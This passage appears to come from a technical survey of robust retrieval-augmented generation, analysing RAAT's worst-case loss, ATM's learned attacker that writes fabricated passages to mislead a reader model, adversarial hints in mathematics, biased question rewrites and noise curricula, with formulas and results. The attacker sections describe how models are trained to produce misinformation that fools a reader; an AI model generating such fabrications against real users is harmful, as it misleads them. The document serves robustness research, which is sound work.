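Let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$ be the losses of one question in $m$ contexts. Ordinary training on all of them lowers the average, and worst-case training lowers the maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\ell_e, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} = \max_e \ell_e$$

A third option is to lower the average and also penalise differences between the losses. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty on their variance:

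$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\ell_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m)$$

Krueger and colleagues sum the losses where the formula here averages them, which only changes the scale of $\beta$. They designed their version for data from several sources, with one average loss per source, but the same formula works for the contexts of a question. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which retested RAAT on other models, calls the variance penalty IRM. But IRM stands for invariant risk minimisation, a different method that Krueger and colleagues compare with their own.

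In an invented example, a reader has a loss of 0.4 with the gold passage alone, 0.5 with unrelated noise added, 0.9 with related noise and 1.2 with counterfactual noise. The average loss is 0.75 and the worst is 1.2. The gap between the largest and smallest losses is 0.8, so RAAT's loss is $1.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 1.264$ before adding the classification loss.

The values themselves matter less than the gradient, which determines how the parameters change. Writing $\Delta = \ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}$, the chain rule gives

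$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \nabla\ell_{\max} + 2w\Delta\,(\nabla\ell_{\max} - \nabla\ell_{\min}) = (1 + 2w\Delta)\,\nabla\ell_{\max} - 2w\Delta\,\nabla\ell_{\min}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.8$, this is 1.16 times the gradient of the largest loss minus 0.16 times the gradient of the smallest. The table compares the weight that each method gives to each context:

| Method | Value | Gold only (0.4) | + unrelated (0.5) | + related (0.9) | + counterfactual (1.2) |
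|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst case | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case with gap penalty (RAAT) | 1.264 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Average with variance penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.853 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.475 |

The weights in each row add up to 1. The variance penalty shifts weight towards the harder contexts but still trains on all of them, at least while $\beta$ is small. In this example, the penalty gives the easiest context a negative weight once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.4, whereas RAAT gives it a negative weight from the start.

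### Making the easy case worse

Training normally lowers a loss by moving against its gradient, so giving a loss a negative weight makes training raise it. The gap penalty can therefore shrink either because the reader improves on the worst context or because it gets worse on the easiest one.

Raising the easy loss is sometimes useful. Krueger and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label better than shape did. In the test data, the link between colour and label was reversed. Training on the average loss gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while worst-case training gave 88.9% and 22.3%. The variance penalty lowered training accuracy to 71.5% but raised test accuracy to 68.7%, because the network stopped using colour. A reader could rely on a similar shortcut, such as copying any name of the right type from the context, which works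 well when the gold passage is alone but fails when a distractor contains another name. However, the coloured digits are an artificial case, designed to contain a misleading shortcut. On three standard image sets and another version of the digits test, the variance penalty came within a point of training on the average loss.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that penalising differences makes no allowance for some cases being harder by nature. Counterfactual noise can create such cases. Suppose the reader does not know the answer to a question, and its context contains one passage with the right answer and one with a false answer. If nothing shows which is right, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. For an answer of one token, the loss is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With the gold passage alone, the loss could be close to zero. Because the reader cannot improve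 on the hard case, it can close this gap only by becoming equally unsure when the gold passage is alone. RAAT's loss would then fall from about 0.74 to 0.69, although the reader would have become worse.

In practice the pull on the easy case is probably weak, because both losses depend on the same parameters. A small update in the example above raises the easiest loss only if

$$\nabla\ell_{\max}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\min} < \frac{0.16}{1.16}\,\lVert\nabla\ell_{\min}\rVert^2$$

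If the two gradients are equally long, the update lowers both losses as long as the angle between the gradients is less than about 82 degrees. It probably is, because the two contexts share a question, a gold passage and a correct answer. The negative weight grows in size with the gap, though, and at a gap of 3 the weights are 1.6 and −0.6.

This assumes that the gradient passes through both losses, as the formula implies. If a program treated the smallest loss as a constant, it would keep the weight of 1.16 and drop the −0.16. The penalty would then only enlarge the update on the worst context and could not make the easy case worse.

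### Results on RAG-Bench

Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with four other ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The first used only gold passages, the second used the top two search results, and the third used RetRobust's mixture. The fourth, called the all-types baseline here, used the same four kinds of context as RAAT but trained on all of them as ordinary examples. The table gives EM for each kind of test context, then the averages. Its last two rows show RAAT with one part removed.

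| Training | Gold only | + unrelated | + related | + counterfactual | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 | 76.50 |
| Top two search results | 73.40 | 74.80 | 69.10 | 65.67 | 70.74 | 77.55 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 | 77.41 |
| All-types baseline | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 | 84.27 |
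| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 | 86.35 |
| RAAT without gap penalty | 83.03 | 79.86 | 80.57 | 82.80 | 81.57 | 85.63 |
| RAAT without classification loss | 82.77 | 82.27 | 80.63 | 81.20 | 81.71 | 85.86 |

These results are from 2024 and come from a model that is now old, so the differences between methods are more interesting than the scores. RAAT beats RetRobust by 11.35 points of EM on average. The all-types baseline, which uses no worst-case selection, accounts for 8.85 of those points, leaving 2.50 for everything specific to RAAT. In F1, the split is 6.86 and 2.08. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the reader every type of noise for every question.

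Even that larger share is hard to interpret, because the all-types baseline also had more training data. It trained on four examples per question (18,000 in total), while RetRobust trained on one (4,500). Its EM was 6.37 points higher than RetRobust's even when the test context contained only the gold passage. Extra practice at reading gold passages and answering in the expected format could explain that gain, but resistance to noise cannot, because those inputs had no noise. Training RetRobust on four times as many examples would have tested this explanation.

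RAAT and the all-types baseline also trained on the same four kinds of context that appear in the test, whereas RetRobust's recipe contains no counterfactual passages and often no gold passage. This match between training and test may matter most for counterfactual noise. RAAT's reader answers correctly almost as often with a false passage as without one. It may have memorised many answers, but it could also have learned to recognise altered passages, since ChatGPT supplied the false names in both training and test.

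RAAT's advantage over the all-types baseline does not look specific to noise either. RAAT leads by 2.90 EM points with the gold passage alone, 1.53 with unrelated noise, 2.67 with related noise and 2.87 with counterfactual noise. When a counterfactual passage joins the gold one, the baseline loses 0.94 EM points and RAAT loses 0.97. By this measure, RAAT made the reader better overall but no less sensitive to noise. RAAT looks more robust in F1, where counterfactual noise lowers its score by 0.86 points and the baseline's by 2.22. A general improvement would not be unusual for adversarial training, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that their method also slightly reduced errors on ordinary images.

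### Are the differences larger than chance?

A test on 3,000 questions gives only an estimate of how a reader would do on all such questions. For a reader with an EM of $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of that estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 3000$ this is about 0.73 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either way. For the difference between two readers tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. But every reader here answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If $q$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two readers gets right, and $d$ is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

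$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}$$

Fang and colleagues do not report $q$. If it were 10%, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Averaging over the four contexts may reduce this, but not by much if a reader tends to get the same questions right in all four.

RAAT beats the all-types baseline by 2.50 points, which is at least about 2.5 standard errors, so the choice of test questions probably does not explain the lead. In the ablations, removing the gap penalty lowers average EM by 0.66 points, and removing the classification loss lowers it by 0.52. But each drop is about one standard error, so either part may have no effect on the average.

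Without the gap penalty, however, EM falls by 2.87 points with unrelated noise, a larger change than the average, and rises by 0.70 with counterfactual noise. Fang and colleagues tracked which contexts had the largest loss during training, and RAAT mostly selected related and counterfactual noise. A reader that rarely trains on unrelated noise may well neglect it, but the penalty probably doesn't correct this directly, because its gradient adds weight to unrelated noise only when that noise already has the largest loss. The penalty gives unrelated noise no weight when its loss is in the middle and negative weight when its loss is the smallest. Any benefit must therefore be indirect, for example through the larger updates on other contexts.

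Chance in training is another possible explanation. Two runs of the same method can differ because of the order of the examples or the random starting values of newly added parts, and the standard errors above do not include this variation. Fang and colleagues report one score per method and no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether differences of two or three points would appear again if the training were repeated.

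### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing the largest loss, the method's central idea. Both ablations keep that choice, and each removes a different part of the method. The all-types baseline lacks the choice, but it also lacks the gap penalty and the classification loss, and it trains on answers from all four contexts. If the effects of the two parts removed in the ablations added up, they would account for 1.18 points of RAAT's 2.50-point gain over this baseline, leaving 1.32 for the choice of the largest loss and all other differences.

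A direct test would keep everything in RAAT the same but update on one of the four contexts chosen at random. A second version could choose randomly in the proportions RAAT ended up using. If this second version matched RAAT, a fixed mixture with more related and counterfactual noise would be enough, and there would be no need to measure the reader's losses during training.

Selecting the worst context may or may not work better than training on all of them. RAAT did better than the all-types baseline even though its main answer loss came from only one context per question at each step. If the baseline also ran for two passes, it trained on 36,000 contexts, while RAAT chose a worst context 9,000 times. But selection helped Goodfellow and colleagues because harmful changes were rare among a vast number of possible ones, so a random sample would miss them. Ordinary training can include all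 four contexts here, so selection may add little.

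## What happens when the attacker is a model that learns too?

RAAT chooses among four ready-made contexts, but a language model can write an endless variety of misleading passages, and sampling them at random may miss the worst ones. A learned attacker trains on its own successes, so it becomes more likely to write the kinds of passage that hurt the reader most. In *ATM*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) alternated between training an attacker and training a reader. The attacker was Mistral-7B and the reader was Llama-2-7B, both chat-tuned models of similar size.

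### One round of ATM

The reader first gets ordinary fine-tuning on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ with retrieved passages. Some extra examples ask it to answer from a single passage, to answer from memory, or to pick out the gold passage. The attacker gets no such preparation. Its prompt tells it to play a "misinformation sharer" and supplies the question and one highly ranked passage to imitate. Each adversarial round then has four steps:

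1. The attacker writes several fabrications for each question.
2. The reader receives the question with one fabrication at a time, and its perplexity on the correct answer becomes that fabrication's score.
3. The fabrications with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and the attacker trains to prefer the more harmful one.
4. The fabrications join the retrieved passages in a shuffled list, and the reader trains to answer correctly from it.

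The shuffling is random, so the attacker learns only how to write.

### Rewarding the attacker

Perplexity is the exponential of the reader's training loss on the correct answer $y$. When the context $x'$ holds only the question $q$ and one fabrication $d'$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y \mid q, d') = \exp\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

It equals 1 when the reader is certain of the correct answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. The table gives made-up values for the General Hospital question, again treating "Steve Burton" as two tokens:

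| Fabrication | P("Steve") | P("Burton") | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names another actor as Jason | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Describes a different Jason | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Describes the studio building | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The passage that names another actor wins, the one about the studio loses, and the middle one plays no part in the attacker's update.

The attacker should write passages with a high reward $r$ (the perplexity) without drifting too far from the model it started as. Otherwise it might find strange text that raises perplexity but resembles nothing a search would return. As a formula, the attacker $A_\phi$ should maximise

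$$\mathbb{E}_{d'\sim A_\phi}\big[r(q,d')\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_\phi \,\|\, A_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original attacker, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the attacker must stay close to the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues this goal using only pairs of a better and a worse text. Its loss for a winning fabrication $d_w$ and a losing one $d_l$, given the retrieved passages $D$, is

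$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{A_\phi(d_w \mid q,D)}{A_{\mathrm{ref}}(d_w \mid q,D)} - \beta\log\frac{A_\phi(d_l \mid q,D)}{A_{\mathrm{ref}}(d_l \mid q,D)}\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before the first update, the attacker and its reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket becomes 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

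DPO uses the perplexities only to decide which passage is preferred. A pair with perplexities of 10 and 1.6 therefore counts as much as a pair with 1.7 and 1.6, although the second difference may mean very little.

The score is also based on the fabrication alone, but the reader will later see it among retrieved passages. Its effect can differ a lot between the two settings, since a gold context prevented most of the harm from false contexts in the MisleadQA tests. Scoring the whole list of passages would measure the relevant harm more directly, but the reader would have to process a much longer input for every fabrication.

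### Training the reader

Zhu and colleagues train the reader with a loss they call MITO. If $D$ is the clean list of retrieved passages and $D'$ the attacked list, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MITO}} = -\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid q,D',y_{<t}) + \alpha\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid q,D,y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid q,D',y_{<t})\big)$$

The first sum is the usual answer loss on the attacked list. The second sum compares the reader's full next-token distribution with and without the attack. Its weight, $\alpha$, is 0.2 by default.

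For example, suppose the clean list gives "Steve" a probability of 0.8, "Jason" 0.1 and everything else 0.1, while the attacked list gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The answer loss for this token is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The KL term is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.6) \approx 0.61$, so the total is $1.20 + 0.2 \times 0.61 \approx 1.33$.

If the clean probabilities stay fixed during an update, the two terms combine into ordinary training on a softened target. The correct token gets a weight of $1/(1+\alpha)$ and the reader's clean prediction gets $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The clean prediction makes up a sixth of the target at $\alpha = 0.2$ and a third at $\alpha = 0.5$. This helps when the clean prediction is good, since it carries information about sensible alternatives. But if the reader gave the correct token a probability of only 0.2 on the clean list, the target for that token falls from 1 to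 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and to 0.73 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the reader learns partly from its own mistake.

If the gradient also passes through the clean probabilities, the reader can close the gap by lowering its confidence on the clean list, much as it could with RAAT's gap penalty. MITO has no answer loss on the clean list that would directly counteract this. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they blocked that gradient.

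### What each round gained

The test lists contained ten passages each, five from a search of Wikipedia and five fabrications by Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that took no part in training. Zhu and colleagues report EM, F1 and Subspan EM, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, so "Actor Steve Burton" would pass. The table gives Subspan EM:

| Llama-2-7B reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
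|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.21 | 56.52 | 38.29 |
| Initial fine-tuning | 49.73 | 66.63 | 46.75 |
| Round one | 53.05 | 66.74 | 47.59 |
| Round two | 57.73 | 69.33 | 48.91 |
| Round three | 56.06 | 67.93 | 48.53 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced between two thirds and four fifths of the total improvement. The adversarial rounds added up to 8.00 points on Natural Questions, far more than the choice of test questions could explain, but only 2.70 on TriviaQA and 2.16 on WebQ.

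All three scores fell in round three. Zhu and colleagues describe this as convergence, but it also means someone has to choose when to stop. Picking round two because it has the best test scores makes the method look slightly better than it is. It would be fairer to choose the round using a separate set of questions.

The weight of the KL term mattered as much as the number of rounds. These are the Subspan EM scores on Natural Questions, where the reader started from 49.73:

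| KL weight $\alpha$ | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.72 | 50.93 | 52.89 |
| 0.1 | 54.67 | 56.73 | 57.21 |
| 0.2 | 53.05 | 57.73 | 56.06 |
| 0.5 | 48.81 | 47.13 | 44.37 |

At a weight of 0.5, the reader scored more than five points lower after the adversarial rounds than before them. The softened target explains why a heavy weight slows learning, but not why the score kept falling. The reader may have become less confident on clean lists, or training may simply have been unstable. One reported run per setting isn't enough to tell.

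The rounds also take a lot of compute. The attacker must write several passages per question, the reader must process each of them, and then training updates all the parameters of both models. Zhu and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs and list the long training time as a limitation. RetRobust trained in only a few hours on one GPU, though on far fewer examples.

### Did the attacker's learning help?

The eight-point gain shows that the whole procedure worked on Natural Questions, but not that the attacker had to learn. The direct test would have been to train a reader against a fixed attacker, which Zhu and colleagues didn't do.

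In the paper's pseudocode, the attacker writes each round's fabrications before its own update, and the reader trains on those passages. If the experiments followed this order, the attacker in round one had been prompted but not yet trained, so its training could not have contributed to that round's gain of 3.32 points. Round two, with a gain of 4.68 points, would be the first to benefit from a trained attacker, but the reader also got another round of training.

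An ablation from round one has the same limitation. With the full attack, the reader reached an F1 of 58.90 on Natural Questions. Without shuffling it reached 56.68, and without fabrications it reached 54.39, slightly below the 55.73 from initial fine-tuning. Fabrications and shuffling both seem useful, but a fixed attacker could supply both.

The KL term may explain more of the gain than the attacker does. Without the term, the attacker still learned, but the best score on Natural Questions was only 3.16 points above the starting point. The term made little difference on TriviaQA, where the best score was 68.83 without it and 69.41 with it. The KL term requires a clean list and an attacked list, and prompted fabrications would be enough for the attacked list.

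The comparison with RAAT doesn't settle the question either. RAAT scored 49.78 on Natural Questions in the same test, about eight points below ATM's best, but ATM's reader had already reached 49.73 before it was trained against any attacker. The training data also differed. RAAT's false passages differ from true ones only by a name, whereas ATM trains on longer lists that contain whole fabricated documents, and the test also uses such lists. Zhu and colleagues do not report retraining RAAT on their own data. On TriviaQA, RAAT had a higher EM score than ATM's second round, 60.64 to 59.77.

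Some evidence suggests that the attacker got stronger. The reader's loss on the attacker's fabrications rose from round to round, even though the reader was training against them. The fabrications also changed. Asked which character Natalie Portman played in Star Wars, the attacker at first gave her real role and added a rumour about a secret second one. By round three it gave the false name "Padmé Naboo", which is close to the correct Padmé Amidala.

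But both models changed between rounds, so the rising loss doesn't measure the attacker alone. Testing every version of the reader against every version of the attacker would separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues did test their readers on fabrications by other models and on a dataset not used in training, but those tests measure how well the gains generalize.

### Fabrications that go wrong

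The attacker can fabricate a passage that turns out to be true. One round-one passage, for example, states that Natalie Portman played Padmé Amidala. The reward gives some protection, because a passage with the correct answer lowers the reader's perplexity and tends to become the losing half of a pair, as this one did. The attacker then learns to avoid such passages. But in the pseudocode the reader trains on all the fabrications, including the losing ones, so a true one still enters its list and serves as an extra gold passage.

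Zhu and colleagues say the attacker's prompt includes the correct answer so that the attacker can avoid it, but the template they print has slots only for the question and the example passage. They describe no later check that the generated passages avoid the answer. *PrismRAG* (2025), which also trains on distractors written by a model, scores each one for its relevance to the question and gold passage and for its similarity to the original in length and format. Those scores would catch a passage that strays off topic but might miss one that is true. Amiraz and colleagues removed passages that contained or supported the answer, and the same filter would work on fabricated passages.

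The opposite problem arises when a list doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer. ATM's stated goal covers only lists with a gold passage, but its training lists are the top search results, and Zhu and colleagues mention no step that ensures each list includes a gold passage. When it is missing, the answer loss trains the reader to give an answer it can get only from memory, or not at all. Yoran and colleagues filtered their questions to avoid this.

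Even when a gold passage is present, the reader model may have no good basis for choosing it over a fluent passage that contradicts it. The model can still lower its loss by learning the usual style of fabricated passages. Several of the published examples have a sensational tone, with openings such as "In a shocking discovery", and a model that learned to reject that tone would do worse against fabrications written in a sober one.

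### Learned attackers after ATM

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) includes ATM's alternating training in its design for a search system. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to mathematics, using a single model as both attacker and solver. The model writes a misleading hint for a problem, then tries to solve the problem with the hint attached.

Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. For each problem, the solver makes eight attempts without a hint, the attacker writes two hints, and the solver makes eight attempts with each. The attacker's reward for a hint $h$ is the drop in the solver's success rate:

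$$R(q,h) = \hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q,h)$$

If the solver succeeds in seven of eight attempts alone and in two of eight with the hint, the reward is $0.875 - 0.25 = 0.625$. If it succeeds in only one of eight attempts alone, no hint can earn more than 0.125, so the attacker gains little from problems that were too hard anyway. The reward also reflects how much harm each hint did, which ATM's pairs do not.

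Zhang and colleagues compared an evolving attacker with fixed hints, a comparison that ATM lacks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on hints from the evolving attacker, on fixed hints that the same model had written before training, and on fixed hints from Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model. Fixed hints helped, but the evolving attacker gave the highest accuracy, and even the stronger model's hints stopped helping sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the solver learns to get past fixed hints, which then no longer expose its current mistakes.

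Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. With equal training budgets, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints when trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, and 53.7 with the better of two standard reinforcement-learning methods. The researchers also gave a standard method 24 attempts per problem, as many as their solver makes. After 40 hours on the same hardware, the standard method still trailed on AIME 2025, a competition test.

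This is better evidence for a learning attacker than anything in ATM, but it may not transfer to retrieved passages. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, so a misleading hint never makes it unanswerable. A misleading passage can make a question about an actor unanswerable, because a false cast list can look exactly like a true one. The gain in resistance to distractors is also less certain than the gain in mathematics. On three tests with generated distractors, the average accuracy loss fell from 10.46 points to 8.06, but the comparison did not include the standard methods run with equal budgets.

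In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolve written attack strategies against search agents. They describe known attacks in the agents' prompts but do not train the agents.

### Changing the question instead of the passages

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use Qwen3-32B as what they call an adversary, which rewrites the user's question. They are concerned that people often ask questions based on a mistaken belief, and that a search then returns passages that agree with it. The adversary adds a false premise, a false claim about the topic, or a sentence about something unrelated, without changing the correct answer. For example, "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" becomes "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"

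The training data came from about 10,000 questions, each rewritten in five ways. A retriever fetched passages for the original question and for every rewrite, and a 14-billion-parameter model then tried to answer all five rewrites with each passage. A passage that led to the correct answer for three of the five rewrites got a robustness score of 0.6. A small reranker learned to predict these scores so that it could move passages that still lead to correct answers when the question is biased to the top.

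This is closer to what Ivgi and Berant call offline augmentation, and is not adversarial training in ATM's sense. The rewriter follows a prompt, gets no reward for causing errors and never changes. The score averages over the rewrites, whereas worst-case training would use the most harmful one. Only the reranker is trained, not the reader. To make the method adversarial, Liu and colleagues would have to reward the rewriter when the current reranker picks a passage that leads to a wrong answer, and then train the rewriter and reranker in turns.

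The method still works well against biased questions. On biased versions of Natural Questions, a Qwen3-8B reader reached 52.6% accuracy with the new reranker and 40.9% with a standard one. Another reranker, trained on the same rewrites with a simpler loss, reached 48.0%. Much of that reranker's gain probably comes from training on Natural Questions rather than from seeing biased wording, because it also raised accuracy on the original, unbiased questions from 46.1% to 54.3%. The full method's clearer benefit is that biased wording lowered the reader's accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for the reranker with the simpler loss.

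## Does it help to adjust the difficulty of the noise during training?

ATM's attacker makes the noise harder as a by-product of its training. A noise schedule instead uses an explicit rule to change the kind or difficulty of the noise as training proceeds. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy examples before hard ones. But a schedule can change both the order of the examples and the overall mixture of easy and hard ones, so a better score could come from either.

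Schedules differ in what drives them:

- A fixed schedule follows a plan made in advance, usually from clean contexts to noisy ones.
- A loss-driven schedule picks whatever the reader currently handles worst. RAAT does this when it trains on the context with the largest loss, and ATM's attacker has a similar effect.
- A progress-driven schedule picks whatever the reader's performance has recently changed on most.

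A fixed schedule that moves from easy to noisy cases is meant to let the reader first learn the answer format and how to take an answer from a passage, since noise makes both harder to learn. But the schedule may increase the noise before the reader has learned them, and the reader may forget the easy cases once training no longer includes them. The review *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends mixing in a small set of old examples to reduce forgetting.

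A loss-driven schedule makes no updates on noise the reader already handles well. However, a high loss doesn't always mean there is something to learn, so the schedule would keep selecting contradictory passages that the reader has no way to resolve. It can also neglect other types of noise, which may have happened with unrelated noise when RAAT was trained without its gap penalty.

A progress-driven schedule skips cases the reader can't learn, because the reader makes no progress on them. But it needs repeated measurements, and random variation in a score can look like progress.

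### Why difficulty matters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reader learns from its own attempts, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it learns from the correct answer, even if it would never have written that answer. A rule-based reward is a score that a short program gives each attempt, for example 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. With this reward, researchers don't need example solutions or a second model to judge the answers.

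Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares several attempts at the same question. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If two of seven attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.58 and each wrong one gets −0.63.

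If all seven attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the reader learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all seven succeed. For a reader that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^7 - (1-p)^7$$

This is about 98% at $p = 0.5$, but only 30% at $p = 0.05$ and 7% at $p = 0.01$. RAAT can train the reader on its worst context because the loss includes the correct answer. A reinforcement-learning schedule that always chose the worst context would often choose one from which the reader learns nothing.

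### RAG-RL: adding distractors step by step

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer multi-hop questions and cite the passages it relied on. They controlled difficulty through the number of distractors. A question with $j$ gold passages and $k$ available distractors gets, at difficulty level $l$,

$$d = \min\big(\max(l + 2 - j,\, 0),\, k\big)$$

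distractors. With three gold passages, for example, level 5 adds four distractors. The gold passages are always present, and the order of the passages is random.

The reward has three parts. A correct answer earns 5 points. Citations earn 5 points multiplied by the share of gold passages cited, minus 2 points for each wrong citation. The third part rewards the right output format and penalises excess text. A correct answer that cites one of two gold passages and one distractor therefore earns $5 + 2.5 - 2 = 5.5$ points, plus the format reward.

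The main experiments compared three training sets of 5,000 questions per dataset:

- Max presents every question at the highest level, which is the difficulty expected in the test.
- Linear raises the level in equal steps from lowest to highest.
- Min-max presents the first half of the questions at the lowest level and the second half at the highest.

The test contexts contained all the gold passages and up to 18 distractors. Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for answers and citations.

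| Training | HotpotQA, answer | HotpotQA, joint | MuSiQue, answer | MuSiQue, joint | 2WikiMQA, answer | 2WikiMQA, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 45.55 | 25.88 | 25.61 | 48.71 | 44.03 |
| Max | 66.04 | 69.76 | 40.91 | 46.20 | 67.99 | 72.25 |
| Linear | 68.71 | 73.30 | 44.68 | 51.14 | 68.92 | 75.40 |
| Min-max | 68.87 | 74.72 | 47.18 | 54.49 | 70.77 | 73.46 |

Both training sets with easy examples gave better results than Max on every dataset. With ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, Akimoto and colleagues found that the best reader for each test had trained on the same proportion of gold passages as the test contained. The difference may come from reinforcement learning, since a reader that rarely finds the right passages among many distractors gets little useful feedback. Consistent with this, the citation reward rose much faster during training with min-max than with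 Max.

Another comparison suggests that a training set can be too hard. Huang and colleagues sorted questions by whether the untrained model could answer them in any of eight attempts. Training only on the questions it could not answer gave a joint F1 of 44.52 on MuSiQue, compared with 46.97 for training only on those it could. The gap is small, perhaps because attempts with wrong answers can still earn different rewards for their citations.

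Shuffling the Linear examples for MuSiQue tested the effect of order alone, because the mixture stayed the same. Joint F1 was 51.14 with the sorted examples and 51.07 with the shuffled ones, so Linear's lead of almost five points over Max came from the mixture. However, this test covered only one dataset and one training set, and it did not include min-max, whose sudden jump in difficulty might make order matter more.

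The easy examples may not have taught the reader much about noise either. On MuSiQue, min-max led Max by 8.29 points of joint F1 when the test context included distractors, and by 11.45 points when it contained only gold passages. Some of the 11.45-point lead is expected, because the easy half of min-max closely resembles the gold-only test.

In another ablation, Huang and colleagues rewarded only the output format. On MuSiQue with distractors, joint F1 still rose from 25.61 to 37.19 with Max and to 41.75 with min-max, so format alone accounts for more than half of min-max's total gain. Min-max still led Max by more than four points, even though this reward did not depend on finding the right passage or answer. The lead may exist because shorter contexts make the format easier to learn, or because two training runs may differ by several points by chance. They report no spread over repeated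 runs, but min-max also beat Max when they trained on 19,900 MuSiQue questions and 40,000 HotpotQA questions.

### When the schedule also changes the data

Other experiments with fixed schedules do not separate order from mixture as clearly. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained models to use a search engine, but replaced the engine during training with a language model that wrote either useful or noisy results on demand. At training step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy results was

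$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s), \qquad b = 4$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. The noise rises slowly at first and faster later. A schedule from 0 to 0.75, for example, has reached only 0.25 halfway through training.

Sun and colleagues also trained the same models with a constant noise probability of 0.5. The schedule produced higher average EM on seven question sets than constant noise did, at 34.47 versus 32.59 for Qwen2.5-3B and 36.07 versus 34.84 for Llama-3.2-3B. But the scheduled runs also contained less noise, which could explain the gain. The noise probability ran from 0 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.25 to 0.5 for Llama, and averaging the formula over training gives about 0.10 and 0.35. Constant noise at those averages would have been a fairer comparison.

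Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CL-RAG*, applied a fixed schedule to ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B. Each context had five passages, and training had three stages:

1. The easy stage included a gold passage and a rewritten version of it, so at least two passages contained the answer.
2. The common stage used the top five search results.
3. The hard stage replaced one of those results with unrelated noise or rewrote it to contain false facts.

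Average EM on four question sets was 53.54 after the easy stage, 57.56 after the common stage and 58.08 after the hard stage. A reader trained without the curriculum scored 55.60, so the curriculum seems to add about 2.5 points. However, Wang and colleagues do not say whether this reader saw the same examples in random order. It may have been trained on different data from the curriculum reader, because its score is very close to the 55.66 of a reader trained only on the top five results.

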